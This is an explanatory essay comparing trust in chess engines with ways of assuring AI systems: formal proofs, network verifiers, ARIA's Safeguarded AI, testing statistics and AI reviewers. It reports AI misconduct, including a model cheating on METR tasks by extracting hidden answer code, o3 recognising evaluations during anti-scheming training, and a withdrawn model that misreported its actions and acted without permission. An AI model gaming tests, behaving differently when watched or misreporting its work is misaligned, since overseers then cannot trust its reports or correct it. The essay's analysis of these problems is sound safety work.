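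The evaluation bar made chess easier for beginners to follow by showing at once that a player had made a mistake, but it did not show how hard the mistake was to avoid. Sagar Shah (2019), an International Master and co-founder of ChessBase India, complained about the reaction to a World Cup game between Alexander Grischuk and Ding Liren. On his 14th move, Grischuk attacked a pawn with his queen. Engines showed that Ding could reply with a bishop move and reach an evaluation of −2.91, an advantage Shah compared to an extra piece. Viewers mocked Grischuk for the blunder and claimed that top players were overrated.

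Ding thought for nearly seven minutes and chose a different move, giving up a rook for a knight. The game ended in a draw. Viewers learned that a win had existed without having to find the moves themselves. Shah's analysis shows that to win after the bishop move, Ding would have had to foresee a series of precise moves ending in a quiet rook move seven moves later. If he had taken a knight at that point instead, Grischuk could have forced a draw.

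### Engines as official measures

Websites and broadcasters now grade human play by how closely it matches an engine's. Lichess, for example, converts the evaluations before and after a move into winning chances and gives the move an accuracy score of

accuracy = 103.17 × e^(−0.0435d) − 3.17,

where d is the number of percentage points lost. A move that loses nothing scores 100, while one that lowers the chance of winning from 59 to 50 per cent scores about 66. Accuracy scores now appear in championship reports, and ChessBase (2025) highlighted a "98% accuracy win" in that year's women's title match. The scores ignore difficulty, so two players who repeat safe moves can score higher than two who fight through a complicated position. A new engine may also grade the same moves differently.

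In 2006 Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko, computer scientists at the University of Ljubljana, used this kind of comparison to rank past world champions. They used a modified version of the engine Crafty to score each move a champion played and the move the engine rated best, then averaged the differences for each champion. José Raúl Capablanca, champion from 1921 to 1927, had the smallest average difference. Critics objected that Crafty was weaker than many of the players it was used to rank.

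Guid and Bratko replied in 2008, in a paper with Aritz Pérez, that an engine doesn't have to be stronger than the players to rank them sensibly. Suppose, as a simple model, that every position has two possible moves and the engine picks the better one 70 per cent of the time. A player who is right 90 per cent of the time will agree with the engine in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 per cent of positions. A player who is right 80 per cent of the time will agree in only 62 per cent, so the stronger player still ranks first.

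The model assumes that the engine's mistakes are unrelated to the players'. A champion whose style happened to match the way Crafty evaluates positions would gain an unfair advantage. Guid and Bratko's tests suggested that a stronger engine or a deeper search was unlikely to reverse the order of players whose scores differed clearly. Their defence is therefore stronger for large differences than for small ones, and it applies to averages over many moves, not to the judgement of a single move.

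Officials also use agreement with engines as evidence of cheating. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed a method that estimates how often a player with a given rating would choose the engine's preferred move in a set of positions. Suppose the expected number of matches is 55 in 100 positions, with a standard deviation of about 5. An honest player would match the engine 75 times or more in only about one in 30,000 such sets. But if officials screen hundreds of thousands of sets, a few honest players will match that often by chance, so officials need a stricter limit or other evidence. The method can also miss someone who consults an engine only once or twice in a game.

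### Learning or obeying

Shah learned at a 2015 tournament how easy it is to repeat an engine's verdict without understanding it. He told the Indian grandmaster Pentala Harikrishna that a bishop move by his opponent would have put him in deep trouble. Harikrishna asked what would have happened if he had castled in reply. Shah had no answer, because castling was not among the engine's top three choices and he had not looked at it. He later found that White would still have had a clear advantage, but only by giving up a pawn.

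The best evidence that people can learn more than this comes from an experiment with AlphaZero. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that its neural network had developed internal counterparts to many human chess concepts, although it had not been trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that humans did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

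AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues compared lines of play that the program preferred with lines it rejected, and searched for simple combinations of these numbers that were consistently higher in the preferred lines. They treated each combination as a candidate concept and tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because these were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

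The four grandmasters were all current or former holders of world championship titles. The blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names them as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The published results are anonymous:

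| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters' scores rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Since the later puzzles were new, they could not have been repeating moves they had just seen. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight rises out of ten changes would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for strange moves. The study had no comparison group working on unrelated puzzles, which would have helped to test this. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the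 study measured agreement with the program, not whether the grandmasters played better chess afterwards.

Some of what makes engines strong may be harder to teach. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) detected human concepts in the early layers of another chess network with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent.

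### What an evaluation leaves out

Speelman, who had doubted that two bishops could beat a knight, now takes it for granted that engines are usually right. In *Hand versus chip* (Speelman, 2025), he objects that an evaluation may be of little use to someone sitting alone at a board. The evaluation is based on both sides finding the best replies, so a position can be winning for a player who remembers the analysis and hopeless for one who doesn't. Speelman therefore advises players to direct the engine "rather than be swept along". When watching a game, he turns the engine on for a second or so to get the evaluation, then often turns it off and tries to work out the reason for it.

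Top players now exploit this gap by preparing moves that an engine ranks below its first choice, because opponents are less likely to have studied them. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which decides who challenges the world champion, Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu played a move that engines had long rated inferior. TechSpot reports that the former title challenger Peter Leko had not seen it in 25 years. The opponent had to think for himself, and Praggnanandhaa won. In another game at the same event, Ian Nepomniachtchi survived one of Praggnanandhaa's prepared lines by defending well.

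These players still trust the engine to confirm that a surprising move is playable, and then rely on their own judgement of what a human opponent will find difficult.

### Why deference made sense

People in chess came to defer to engines gradually, and mostly on tasks where the engines had already beaten them. Human planning still seemed valuable after Deep Blue's victory, so players kept correcting their engines until the corrections stopped helping. Correspondence players competing for a title went on looking for improvements for another two decades.

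The evidence for trusting engines was also unusually good. A game produces a clear result within hours, anyone can replay it, and strong engines are free, so a sceptic can test an evaluation by playing on from the position. Engines have played an enormous number of games, mostly from positions like those people ask about. A player who wrongly trusts an engine usually loses a game or a few rating points, and other players can study the refutation the same day.

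## How far proofs and certificates carry over to AI systems

Wrongly trusting a chess engine usually loses a game, but an AI that writes software for a power station could do far more damage, so people would like a proof before they rely on it. The proof could be about the software the AI has written or about the AI's own behaviour. Proofs about the software are already practical, but it is not practical to prove how a large AI model will behave, and nobody has precisely defined "it causes no serious harm".

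### Accepting work from an AI that nobody trusts

In his 1998 thesis, George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it will follow certain rules when run. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that AI should write such software. A person decides on the specification, and the AI writes both the program and the proof. A small checker then checks the proof, and the computer runs the program only if the proof passes. The check doesn't depend on the AI being honest or on anyone understanding how the AI works.

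Proof checking carries over well from mathematics to AI systems, because a proof kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whoever wrote it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a checker can be just a few hundred lines long.

A proof is also harder to cheat than a test. Suppose an AI has to write a program that removes the minus sign from negative numbers, and the developers test it on −2, 0 and 5. A program that stores only those three answers would pass, but nobody could prove it correct, because the proof has to cover every number. Dalrymple makes this point in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

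Certificates also work for some physical control systems. Suppose a controller keeps a tank of water near a target temperature. Each minute it halves the difference from the target, and the weather then adds or removes up to 1 degree. A tank that starts within 2 degrees of the target will stay within 2 degrees, because the difference after a minute is at most 2/2 + 1 = 2. The range from −2 to +2 degrees is therefore a certificate that the tank stays near its target. A more complicated system may need a certificate that no person could find by hand. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for ARIA's research programme, proposes that AI should search for such certificates while a small, trusted program checks them.

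### What the checker cannot settle

A checker confirms only that a program meets its specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. A better specification also requires the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. If an AI also drafts the specification, somebody has to check it for gaps like this. Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over proving.

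Tegmark and Omohundro write that even the most powerful AI cannot prove a false theorem. This holds in a consistent logic, but two real checkers accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Users also have to make sure that the program they run is the one that passed the check, and test the unproved code around it, where researchers found most of the bugs in verified software.

Much of what people ask of AI has no specification. No checker can confirm that a summary is fair or that career advice is good. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk to AI safety researchers, argues that verified software written by AI is welcome but cannot replace work on AI safety, partly because AI restricted to writing such software could not compete with more general systems.

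### Proving that a small change makes no difference

Researchers who try to prove something about a neural network itself often study local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input do not change the network's answer. Suppose a network takes n numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and gives every possible label a score. Write f_k(x) for the score of label k on input x. The network is robust at input a, with label c and tolerance ε, if

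f_c(x) > f_k(x) for every other label k and every x with |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

For example, take an input of two numbers, a = (0.5, 0.2), and a tolerance of 0.1. Then x₁ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3]. Suppose the network has two labels, "stop" and "go", and the score for "stop" exceeds the score for "go" by 2x₁ − x₂. This difference ranges from 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 to 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. It is always positive, so these two calculations show that the network outputs "stop" for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

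Real networks calculate many such sums, often replace negative results with zero, and feed the results into further sums. The calculated intervals become wider than the true ranges. Suppose a second sum is x₁ − x₂, which lies in [0.1, 0.5], and the next layer subtracts it from the first sum. The result is x₁, which lies in [0.4, 0.6]. But a program that stores only the two intervals calculates a range from 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.

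One remedy is to track how each result depends on the original inputs. Another is to split the range, as Hales did for the Kepler conjecture. Splitting the range of x₁ in half raises the lower limit in this example from 0 to 0.1. A program can also handle positive and negative values of a sum as separate cases, but 50 such sums could produce about 10¹⁵ combinations.

### The largest networks that verifiers attempt

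Researchers compare their programs in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on 25 sets of problems and seven programs that completed the evaluation. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines both remedies and runs on graphics processors. NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. The networks varied enormously in size, which researchers measure in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts:

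| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone remains stable within a certain region |
| Two image classifiers of the transformer type | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Estimator of how long an aircraft part will last | 60,000 to 262,000 | For example, small changes in sensor readings have a limited effect |
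| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same after changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |

Language models are also transformers, but far larger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and about 13 million times as many as the larger of the two transformers in the competition. The people who set the transformer problems kept those networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next competition for July 2026, but a year's progress is very unlikely to close the gap.

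The two small transformers label only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly. A network can be robust and wrong, since robustness requires only that its answer stay the same when the input changes slightly. Robustness is also a poor fit for language, where adding "not" is a small change that should change the answer. The proof in the drone problem is about a second neural network that researchers trained to imitate the drone's motion, so it covers the real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

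These verifiers also offer less assurance than a SAT solver with a certificate. A program that reports that a property fails must supply an input that violates it, which anyone can check by running the network on that input, but a program that reports that the property holds needs no comparable evidence. The organisers treat that answer as correct unless another program finds a valid counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and a right one earns 10. The last-placed program, SobolBox, can report that a property holds after only sampling inputs, without proving it. Some programs also reported outputs that differed from those of the standard software for running the networks, so Kaulen and colleagues recalculated them.

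### Proofs based on how a network works

A verifier of this kind treats a network as a long list of sums. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues tried to write shorter proofs by first working out how a network does its job. They trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

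The simplest proof is to run the transformer on every possible input. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 17 million inputs, but with 20 numbers there are more than 10³⁶. If researchers discover that the transformer gives the most weight to the largest number and copies it, they can measure how strongly each number outweighs each smaller one, which takes only 2,016 comparisons. They can then calculate an upper limit on how much the rest of the network could interfere.

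Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the transformer led to shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter limits. Their main obstacle was what they call structureless errors, small leftover effects that no explanation accounts for. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which a hundred leftover effects of size 0.01 all push in the same direction and add up to 1, although with random directions the total would usually be around 0.1. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case proofs.

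The transformers had one layer, lacked some standard parts and did only a toy task. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two later papers on the method, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, and presents the method as a way to judge whether an explanation of a network is accurate and simple. It is useful for research on how networks work, but far from being able to certify a language model.

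Another approach is to replace the network with code that can be proved correct. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automatic tool that analyzed a network trained to add and wrote the algorithm it had learned as Python code. His team then proved that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly. The proof covers only the code, so a user has to run the code instead of the network. The example is also limited because people already knew how to program addition.

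### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and his 16 co-authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want guarantees about what an AI does to the world outside the computer. They call their family of approaches guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

| Component | What it does | Example for a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and how uncertain this is | Roads, weather, other vehicles and pedestrians |
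| Specification | States which effects are acceptable | Driving rules, with a smaller set for a backup system |
| Verifier | Proves that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or limits the probability that it does not | A limit on the probability of a collision |

The guarantee can cover the actions an AI proposes rather than the inside of a neural network. The verifier can check each action, which would extend the method for accepting AI-written code to actions in the world. The car would also carry monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold and switch to the backup system if they do not. Intel's engineers used similar checks for the assumptions behind their Core i7 proofs.

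Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Standard sets of tests are at level 2, a formal proof is at level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read is at level 10. They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee but see no need for level 10, since a small program can check the proof instead.

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call provable safety the only path that guarantees control of AI as capable as people. They argue that if no proof of safety exists, the system probably has a weakness, and a hostile AI will probably find it. Under their plan, chips would run only programs that come with a proof that they obey the rules, and most of the powerful systems in use would be ordinary programs instead of neural networks. The plan needs both the proofs and a worldwide standard for chips. Their argument also assumes that the proof covers every way an AI could cause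 harm, since a hostile AI can use any weakness the specification leaves out.

### The critics' case

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs are about symbols, and that no one has proved how any engineered system will behave in the physical world. NASA engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, about 40 per cent of missions would still fail even with perfect software.

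He applies the same argument to machines that make DNA. Proving that a new sequence is harmless would require predicting its effect on a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a body has about 36 trillion cells. The prediction would also need accurate starting data, and a map of one millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes. For misinformation, it is not even clear what to model, because a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

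Dickson's last objection is that even a flawless proof about a DNA machine does not establish that the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof, with no defects or hidden changes. Someone using a chatbot over the internet has no way to inspect it. Ammann treats this as an open problem and suggests that cryptography and secure hardware might help.

An older objection is that a world model may be wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

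### The proponents' replies

Replying to Dickson in the comments on the essay, Omohundro argued that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience and that engineers have good formal models for their fields. Another commenter replied that nobody has derived from fundamental physics how water freezes under pressure, and that engineers get the values they need by measuring. Even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough because, as Dalrymple and colleagues themselves point out, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply.

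Dalrymple and colleagues would include the world model's uncertainty in the guarantee. Suppose an AI provably stays safe for n steps within the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The AI will then stay safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. The guarantee still depends on observation, because somebody has to estimate ε by comparing the model with the world.

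They also argue that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't make them more accurate. They further argue that if an AI can reliably carry out dangerous plans, somebody could model its world well enough for a safety proof. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan and can correct it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every plan.

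Omohundro's best reply is that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, rather than having to verify whatever already exists. CompCert and seL4 support this. He says in the same discussion that his main aim is to protect infrastructure from AI attacks. When a commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere, he agreed that this could be a huge problem.

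One reader complained that the real proposal was only to stop DNA machines from making certain pathogens, and that Dickson had attacked a harder one. Dickson's demand for a simulated body doesn't apply to that narrower proposal, but it does apply to the more ambitious idea, which Dickson also finds in the 2024 paper, of limiting the risk from any sequence.

### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA backed Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop these ideas, with £59 million and made Dalrymple its first director. In early 2024, ARIA planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks what the AI does.

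In November 2025 Dalrymple explained why ARIA had stopped choosing a team to train specialised AI for the programme. Each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, so AI would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. The agency moved £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled a planned second phase of projects on physical systems, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says AI progress disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available.

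Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now focuses on using AI to verify software and hardware, starting with cybersecurity. By December 2026 ARIA was funding eight such projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to verifying code on millions of Android devices. ARIA also invited teams to attack verified systems, which should help find bugs that the proofs miss.

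ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the lack of political agreement, so the change does not show that guaranteed safe AI is impossible. But the programme has moved away from its original attempt to guarantee what AI does in the physical world and towards software, where people can usually write a specification.

### Why "no serious harm" is different from addition

The precedents for proof mostly have settled specifications. An adder for 64-bit numbers a and b must output (a + b) mod 2⁶⁴, the remainder when their sum is divided by 2⁶⁴. That takes one line, and no engineer disputes it. The Riemann hypothesis takes one sentence and a definition that experts had already examined. A proof that a large AI model does no serious harm would differ in several ways:

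| | 64-bit adder | Large AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | One line that everyone accepts | No agreed definition of harm |
| What the proof has to describe | A circuit and its inputs | The model, its users and everything they affect |
| Internal structure | Engineers designed parts that a proof can follow | Training produced it, and people understand little of it |
| Changes | None after manufacture | Developers retrain it and connect it to new tools |

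Better tools might deal with the last two rows, for example by repeating a proof automatically after every change, but they would not settle how to define harm. Suppose 20 of 100 patients will die without an operation, and the operation itself kills 1 in 100. A rule against any action that might kill someone would forbid an AI surgeon from operating. A rule that the AI must cause no more deaths than doing nothing would allow the operation, but it would also allow the AI to save all 20 patients and deliberately kill 10 others. Ammann gives an example of a specification that limits harm relative to doing nothing, and anyone who uses it will have to deal with such cases.

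Replacing harm with something measurable causes another problem, because an AI that has to keep reported injuries low could succeed by making injuries hard to report. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this risk and reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal definition of their goal. They are right, but a human tester, unlike a proof checker, can notice a kind of harm that nobody thought to list.

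The difficulty appears even when only software is involved. Another commenter on Dickson's essay asks how one could specify that a program will never send innocent-looking requests that together trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. Writing that specification would require knowing how every other system on the internet can fail. Proving that a program resists attack is much easier, because the proof needs to describe only the program and what can reach it.

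### Narrower properties that people can specify

Some useful safety properties have short specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues give further examples, including DNA synthesis machines that cannot make certain pathogens, chips that work only for a limited time, and faithful translation of programs between languages. The containment of an AI agent can also be specified precisely, much like the rules about access rights that the seL4 team proved its kernel enforces.

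| Property | Short specification | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Secure login | Nobody gets in without valid credentials | Stolen passwords |
| Contained AI agent | The agent can change only listed files and contact only listed addresses | Harm it does through those files and addresses |
| Restricted DNA machine | The machine never makes a sequence on a given list | Dangerous sequences that are not on the list |
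| Time-limited chip | The chip stops on a set date unless someone renews it | Anything it calculates before then |
| Translated program | The new program gives the same output as the old one for every permitted input | Mistakes in the old program |

Most of these properties belong to the equipment around an AI, so engineers can prove them without understanding the AI. But the proofs cover only what the specification includes. If the specification omits timing, a contained agent might learn secrets from timing differences, as a Spectre attack does.

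Containment also becomes less useful as the AI is given more to do. It is easy to specify that an agent can contact no one, and such an agent can do little damage. But an agent that answers a company's email needs permission to write to customers, and a proof that it writes only to customers does not rule out a fraudulent invoice.

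## How far track records and multiple checkers carry over to AI systems

Where no proof is available, the owner of an AI agent that writes to customers can still test it on thousands of emails and count the mistakes. Developers and outside groups already run such tests, called evaluations, each of which is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's performance. Like a chess engine's game results, the scores give people a track record to look at when they cannot judge the model's reasoning.

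A chess engine's rating describes its average play, but a safety claim about an AI system is mostly about rare failures. Measuring how often rare failures happen takes far more tests than measuring average performance.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an AI causes serious harm with probability p each time somebody uses it, and that one use has no effect on the next. The chance that it gets through n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible after n clean tests follows in three steps:

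1. Set the chance of a clean record at 5 per cent, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides. This gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes n tests without a failure, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its true failure rate is no higher than 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because a system with a higher failure rate would pass all n tests less than 5 per cent of the time. A thousand tests without a failure support a limit of 3 in 1,000. A limit of one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails. Even that limit might not be low enough, because an AI used 10 million times a day could still cause serious harm up to ten times a day on average.

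Software that controls aircraft has to meet a much stricter standard, which Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They calculate that if all anyone knows about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Establishing an even chance of surviving the next billion hours therefore takes a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. They conclude that even if engineers built software this reliable, nobody would know until people had used it for a very long time.

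Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They also considered whether testers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. At that pace, the program would need 23 fixes to meet an aircraft standard, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

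AI developers can test faster than aircraft makers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If each test took an hour, 10,000 copies would finish 3 million tests in under two weeks. Butler and Finelli allowed for exceptions when tests run quickly. By their figures, a system that receives one input a month could meet even the aircraft standard after 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. But they pointed out that somebody also has to decide whether each result is right. At ten minutes per test, one person would need about 250 working years to check 3 million results.

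### Tests that resemble real use

The rule of three applies only if the tests are a fair sample of what will happen in use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use a reliability result from one site to work out the reliability at another.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work on long tasks. When a limited number of staff began using it, they saw kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring before restoring access.

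Short tests cannot easily cover long tasks, because each step is another chance for something to go wrong. If a model takes an unwanted action once in 10,000 steps, a ten-step test will reveal this about one time in 1,000, but a job of 5,000 steps will include at least one such action about 39 per cent of the time.

A large set of tests can also have little variety. Suppose a developer writes 30,000 situations and has software reword each one 100 times. If the model always passes or fails all the versions of a situation together, the 3 million tests give no more information than 30,000 would, and the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. A fair sample of ordinary use also provides little information about how the model will perform against people who search for inputs that make it fail, as the programs trained to beat KataGo did.

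### A system that stays the same

A track record applies only to the version of a system that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time. AI developers change their models every few months, and these changes are much larger than a bug fix.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more often went ahead without asking permission. OpenAI's tests caught these problems, but anyone who relied on the predecessor's record to judge the new model would have missed them.

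A developer's general history is not much more help. If all that is known about a method is that it has produced a safe product n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability of success next time as (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90 per cent after eight successes. The formula assumes that the next product is of the same kind as the others, but each new AI model can do things that earlier ones could not.

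Chess engines change often, as AI systems do, but the Stockfish team can play tens of thousands of games for each change to see whether the new version is stronger. That many tests of an AI system would not reveal whether a one-in-a-million failure had become ten times as common.

### Results that somebody can score

The rules of chess determine who has won, but it can be much less clear whether an AI has passed a test. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than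 with any other public model it had tested using the same software.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

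The tests can also be wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower a model's score while problems seen in training raise it, so the score alone doesn't show which error is larger.

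For a safety record, a missed failure is the more dangerous mistake. If the scorer detects only a fraction d of failures, a clean record of n tests gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/(dn) instead of 3/n. A scorer that misses half the failures therefore doubles the number of tests needed for the same bound. If it never recognises a certain kind of failure, the record is worthless for that kind, however many tests there are.

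### Models that recognise a test

The Pentium divided the same way whether or not Nicely was checking it, but an AI model may behave differently if it can tell that it is in a test. Some models now write about this possibility in their reasoning.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its user. The rate of covert behaviour in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model's reasoning also referred more and more often to being evaluated during training. When they changed how aware the model was of being tested, greater awareness led to less covert behaviour. They therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

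If a model recognises a share r of its n tests and always behaves well in those, only the other (1 − r)n tests are informative, and the limit becomes 3/((1 − r)n). If the model passes 3 million tests but recognises 90 per cent of them, the limit is one failure in 100,000. This is probably optimistic, because tests of the most dangerous situations may be the easiest to recognise.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. It found the model's open misconduct reassuring about OpenAI's ability to catch problems, because monitoring that picked up cheating and attempts to conceal it would probably also pick up something worse. METR might become more worried if future models appear to misbehave much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Outsiders cannot establish whether this has happened by testing a model before release. METR thinks that would take deep access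 to the developer's internal systems.

The argument is reasonable, but it makes a track record less useful as evidence. In chess, more wins are always better evidence of strength. If a cleaner record can mean either that a model is safer or that its problems are better hidden, people need other evidence to tell which is true.

### Using AI models to check one another

Since nobody can read millions of test results, developers often have another AI model score them. AI models can also review an agent's actions before they take effect. If two models review the same actions, multiplying their error rates can understate the risk, as it can with separately written programs, because both may miss the same harmful actions. If the first reviewer misses 1 harmful action in 100 and the second misses half of those, 1 in 200 will get past both, which is only half as many as would get past the first alone.

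Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts some overlap in errors even between checkers that share nothing, and AI models usually share a great deal, including much of their training text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree 33 per cent of the time.

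The 60 per cent figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often the second model errs when the first does. Such matches matter whenever people treat agreement as confirmation. Models from the same developer or with the same design had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

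Goel, Strüber and colleagues found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They measured how much more the models' mistakes overlapped than their accuracy would predict, and this excess grew as models became more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Both papers studied models that are now old, mostly on multiple-choice questions, so their figures are not estimates of how often today's reviewers would let the same harmful action through.

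Developers cannot establish that checkers fail independently by running them together for a long time. Butler and Finelli imagine program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were unrelated, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they failed together a thousand times as often, testers would still most likely see no joint failure in 100 years. Testing can therefore reveal a strong link between failures but cannot rule out a weaker one.

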